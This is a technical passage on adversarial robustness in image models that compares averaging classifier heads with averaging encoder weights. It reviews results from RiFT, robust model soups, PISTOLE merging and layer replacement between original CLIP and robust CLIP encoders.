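$$\frac{(1-\alpha)m_0+\alpha m_1}{\lVert(1-\alpha)v_0+\alpha v_1\rVert_1}\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\alpha)m_0+\alpha m_1}{(1-\alpha)\lVert v_0\rVert_1+\alpha\lVert v_1\rVert_1}$$

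The right-hand side always lies between m₀/‖v₀‖₁ and m₁/‖v₁‖₁. The left-hand side is larger whenever the two gradients have opposite signs at some pixel, because those entries partly cancel.

In an example with two pixel values, both heads have a margin of 1, and their gradients are (3, −1) and (3, 1). Each gradient has an L1 norm of 4, so a perturbation of 1/4 per pixel reduces either head's margin to zero. The midpoint of the two heads has the same margin but a gradient of (3, 0), so the perturbation must be 1/3. It is larger because the heads depend on the second pixel in opposite directions, and these effects cancel in the average.

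The guarantee covers only images that both heads get right. If one head is robust on 60% of the test images and the other on 55%, the guarantee may cover as few as 15%. On the remaining images, the result depends on which head has the larger margin. Wortsman and colleagues found that the text-prompt head tends to be more confident on shifted images and the trained head on ImageNet, so the average often follows the better head. Under attack, however, a fooled head can be confidently wrong and determine the average's prediction even when the other head is right.

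Differences in scale between heads complicate the choice of α. Multiplying one head's weights and biases by nine does not change its own decisions, but it gives that head 90% of the influence at α = 0.5. The same α may therefore produce very different mixtures in different experiments.

For the original CLIP encoder, the guarantee is of little use at the usual perturbation sizes, because text prompts alone fail on almost every image under attack. It is more useful for an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, where text prompts withstand attacks on many images and a probe might too. Averaging the two heads on a FARE encoder would take little compute, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

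### Why encoder weights carry no such guarantee

Each layer in the encoder multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights, so scores are not linear in the weights. A simple example is the network s = w₂w₁x, which has one input and two weights. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give s = x, so the two networks compute the same function and are equally robust. Averaging their weights gives (0, 0), and the resulting network outputs 0 for every input.

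Wortsman and colleagues note that interpolating between two networks trained from separate random starting points produces a network no more accurate than an untrained one. Interpolation works for CLIP because the fine-tuned encoder started from the original weights and usually stays close to them.

How close it has to stay follows from a second-order expansion. Let Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of one score with respect to the weights. For a short path,

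$$s_{\theta_\alpha}(x)\approx(1-\alpha)\,s_{\theta_0}(x)+\alpha\,s_{\theta_1}(x)-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

Without the last term, averaging weights would be the same as averaging scores, and the guarantee for heads would carry over. The term grows with the square of the distance between the models. In the two-weight network, moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.2) changes the score from x to 1.32x. The average of the two scores is 1.16x and the midpoint network gives 1.155x, an error of less than half a percent. For the move from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), the term is exactly x, so the midpoint network's score is zero.

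Adversarial fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights further from the originals than clean fine-tuning does, which makes the interpolation path longer. In the PMG-AFT paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked the relative distance between the original and fine-tuned weights on TinyImageNet, and it grew steadily under both kinds of fine-tuning.

High clean accuracy along the whole path does not guarantee robustness. An image is protected only if the correction stays smaller than the averaged margin at every perturbed version of it, and clean accuracy tests this only on the unperturbed image. Someone who needs the guarantee can average the two models' scores instead of their weights. The argument about positive margins then applies again for any pair of encoders, but each image has to pass through two networks.

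### Interpolating robust classifiers that are not CLIP

The most detailed experiments with a robust endpoint use ordinary image classifiers. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of networks that were robust to different kinds of attack. (A "model soup" is an average of several fine-tuned versions of one model.) They started from a robust ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, with 76.88% accuracy on clean images, and fine-tuned copies of it for up to three passes over the data. One copy was fine-tuned only on clean images.

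Croce and colleagues plot the results of interpolating between the robust model and that copy, which move smoothly from high robust accuracy at 4/255 to high clean accuracy. They attacked 5,000 images with a 40-step version of the adaptive PGD attack from AutoAttack.

Some of their mixtures were more robust than either endpoint, but in those cases both endpoints had been adversarially trained. One was robust to attacks under the usual per-pixel limit, and the other was a copy of it fine-tuned against attacks with limited Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, the mixture most robust to the per-pixel attack put 90% of the weight on the original. On ImageNet, the best one put more than 100% on the original and a negative weight on the copy. A search over α for robustness should therefore include values outside the range 0 to 1.

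Croce and colleagues started from a robust model because, they write, brief adversarial fine-tuning doesn't work well from an ordinary classifier. TeCoA and FARE instead start from an ordinary CLIP and fine-tune it to be robust, so the path between the original and fine-tuned weights may be longer and less smooth.

They also used the mixtures for natural distribution shifts. They searched 460 combinations of four models, three robust to different attacks and one fine-tuned on clean images, using 1,000 labelled images from each of eight test sets. The best combinations averaged 64.24% accuracy, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training and 56.09% for adversarial training.

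#### RiFT: retraining one unimportant layer

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, combine interpolation with a careful choice of which weights to change. Their method, RiFT, begins with an adversarially trained network, here ResNets on small-image datasets, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each layer, search for the weight change that raises the loss on attacked images most, with the size of the change limited to 10% of the layer's weights. The layer with the smallest increase is the least critical for robustness.
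2. Fine-tune only that layer on clean images for ten epochs.
3. Interpolate between the robust weights (α = 0) and the fine-tuned weights (α = 1). Keep the α with the highest clean accuracy among those that lose no more than 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

Layers differ widely by this measure. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points, while the worst change to another lowered it by 53.03 points, nearly all of the network's robust accuracy.

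The chosen α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9. Across three architectures and three datasets, clean accuracy rose by between 0.5 and 2.5 points and robust accuracy hardly changed. The attack was ten-step PGD at 8/255. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues also report what happens when other layers are fine-tuned:

| Layers fine-tuned on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
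|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last layer only | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |

The bottom row repeats the result for RiFT's final, interpolated model. The other fine-tuned rows are inconsistent with RiFT's rule for choosing α, so they may not have gone through the same interpolation step. That would account for part of their disadvantage, which is only about one point. The rule for choosing α also partly explains why robust accuracy stays constant. Because Zhu and colleagues picked checkpoints by their test accuracy, differences of a few hundredths of a point are not meaningful.

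At the start of the path, moving away from the robust weights raised robust accuracy by about 0.3 points and also raised clean accuracy. Because the other endpoint is no more robust than the start, this early part of the path lies above the straight line between the endpoints when robust accuracy is plotted against clean accuracy.

The two endpoints of this interpolation are close together, though. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned with a small learning rate on the dataset the network had already been trained on, so both endpoints are robust. Fine-tuning all layers lowered this ResNet's robust accuracy by less than a point, whereas Hua and colleagues' robust Swin-B lost nearly all its robustness in full fine-tuning on clean data. An original CLIP encoder and a FARE encoder differ much more than Zhu and colleagues' endpoints do.

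### Merging robust and ordinary CLIP encoders

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared PMG-AFT with several baselines, including weight interpolation. They plotted weight interpolation as a single point for ViT-B/32, with average clean accuracy on one axis and average accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 on the other. PMG-AFT scored higher on both measures.

That comparison doesn't show whether interpolation beats the straight line between the original CLIP and TeCoA, because PMG-AFT is far above that line. The original CLIP averaged 60.0% on clean images and 17.4% under attack, and TeCoA averaged 47.0% and 27.0%. At PMG-AFT's clean accuracy of 55.7%, the line passes through 20.5% under attack, while PMG-AFT reached 32.0%. Interpolated weights could therefore have been ten points above the line and still done worse than PMG-AFT. The line is also high partly because the attack was weak, since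 AutoAttack reduced the original CLIP's accuracy from 17.4% to 1.7%.

Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War No More*, study merging directly. They take one CLIP encoder fine-tuned on clean images and one fine-tuned adversarially, and describe each by its displacement from the original weights θ₀, known as a task vector. With α = 0 for the robust encoder, a plain merge is

$$\theta_0+(1-\alpha)(\theta_{\text{rob}}-\theta_0)+\alpha(\theta_{\text{clean}}-\theta_0)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{rob}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

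The two coefficients add up to 1, so the original weights cancel, leaving ordinary interpolation between the two fine-tuned encoders. Dong and colleagues report that this gives a "near-linear trade-off" and propose a merge that treats each weight separately.

The summary of *Tug-of-War No More* on the website Paper Notes gives averages over 14 datasets for ViT-L/14 with text prompts, and the attack is AutoAttack at 2/255.

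| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 61.56% | 43.26% |
| FARE | 65.50% | 42.97% |
| PMG-AFT | 64.46% | 45.74% |
| Plain merge | 66.57% | 44.54% |
| Merge with masks | 67.78% | 45.69% |
| Merge with masks and both refinements | 69.24% | 47.65% |

The merges use a PMG-AFT encoder as the robust model. The plain merge's clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher than in the PMG-AFT row, and its robust accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

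The merge kept 44.5% robust accuracy, more than a straight line between the accuracies of its two endpoints would give. The table has no row for the clean-fine-tuned endpoint, but its robust accuracy at 2/255 is probably close to zero, as it is for the original CLIP. If that endpoint had a clean accuracy of 73%, about what the original encoder averages in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the line from PMG-AFT would give 34% robust accuracy at the merge's clean accuracy. Even if the endpoint classified every clean image correctly, the line would give only 43.0%.

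"Near-linear" can therefore describe only part of the path. If robust accuracy kept falling at the plain merge's rate per point of clean accuracy gained, it would not reach zero until clean accuracy was about 145%, which is impossible. Robustness must drop much faster somewhere closer to the clean endpoint. A user who raises α in small steps loses less robustness per point of clean accuracy at first than later, and the published figures don't show where the change occurs.

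#### Masking the weights that conflict

The masks in the full method, called PISTOLE, come from gradients. For each weight, PISTOLE measures how strongly the clean loss and the adversarial loss react to a change, and scales both measurements to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer. If g is the adversarial loss's sensitivity to a weight, the clean displacement of that weight gets multiplied by

$$(1-g)^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa\ge1$$

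With κ = 2, a weight with g = 0.9 keeps 1% of its clean displacement and a weight with g = 0.1 keeps 81%. The robust displacement is scaled the same way, using the clean loss's sensitivity. Each model's changes are therefore kept mainly in the weights that matter little to the other's objective.

One refinement measures sensitivity along a path of small harmful weight changes instead of at a single point. The other gives more influence to predictions that are highly sensitive to weight changes. By default PISTOLE uses α = 0.2, so the robust displacement counts four times as much as the clean one.

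With the masks alone, the merge matched PMG-AFT's robust accuracy almost exactly and added 3.3 points of clean accuracy. With both refinements, it was also 1.9 points more robust than PMG-AFT. Its lead over FARE in clean accuracy is less certain. In Schlarmann and colleagues' own results, FARE averages 67.5% on clean images over 14 datasets. If the merge was tested on the same datasets, its lead is under two points instead of almost four.

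The variant closest to interpolating between robust and original CLIP replaces the clean-fine-tuned encoder with the original one. The original encoder's displacement is zero, so the merge only masks and shrinks the robust displacement. The sum of clean and robust accuracy was 114.93 for this variant, compared with 116.89 for the full method, 111.11 for the plain merge and 110.20 for PMG-AFT. Most of the improvement over the plain merge therefore comes from undoing part of the weight change made by adversarial fine-tuning, which requires no clean fine-tuning.

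Masks also shrink the displacements, so a masked and a plain merge with the same α lie at different distances from the original CLIP. A plain merge with a better α might close some of the gap. Plotting both methods over a range of α would show how much the masks themselves contribute.

If both endpoints are public, merging them does not keep the model secret either. The attacker is missing only the mixing coefficient α and can compute one perturbation against several mixtures at once.

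### Replacing some layers and keeping others

Plain interpolation uses the same α for every layer. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in effect used α = 0 for some layers and α = 1 for others. They started with the original CLIP and replaced its layers one after another, from the input upwards, with those of a FARE or TeCoA encoder.

On Caltech-256, the original encoder had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Swapping in only FARE's embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised this to 55.0%. Adding the attention module of FARE's first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers made little further difference.

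Nie and colleagues attribute this to two changes near the input. FARE's embedding layer amplifies coarse image structure and suppresses fine detail, where much of a perturbation lies. The output of its first attention module also now barely depends on the image. The average cosine similarity between the module's output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in the original CLIP.

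The robust accuracies are surprisingly high. An accuracy of 80.7% means an attack success rate of at most 19%, while the complete FARE encoder trained at 4/255 had a rate of about 47% on Schlarmann and colleagues' 13 unseen datasets. Caltech-256 is an easy task for CLIP, which explains some of the difference. The result also depends on whether AutoAttack used each hybrid's gradients or reused perturbations computed on the original CLIP.

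On ImageNet, which FARE had trained on, the first few replacements of original layers with FARE's raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers-102, a dataset of flower species that FARE had not trained on, both declined as more layers came from FARE. Nie and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting in the deeper layers, which combine image details into meanings. If they are right, a merged encoder should take its first layers from the robust encoder and most of the others from the original.

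Their own method, R-Adapt, keeps all the original weights. It blurs the input slightly and inserts a fixed pattern into the first block to imitate FARE's attention, which varies little with the input. They report that the version that learns this pattern from 2,000 attacked images has 10.8% higher clean accuracy and 4.4% higher robust accuracy than FARE, averaged over 16 datasets. The decisive test is an attack that follows gradients through the blur and the inserted pattern, since the method leaves almost all of the network unchanged.

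RiFT's measurements on a ResNet-18 point to a different part of the network. Disturbing a layer near the output hurt robustness most, and disturbing one in the middle hurt it least. However, the two experiments changed the layers in different ways. Zhu and colleagues looked for the most harmful change to a layer's weights, which may well ruin clean classification too, while Nie and colleagues inserted weights that already worked in another encoder. Choosing α layer by layer for CLIP would require repeating the replacement test with intermediate values of α and running a new white-box attack on each mixture.
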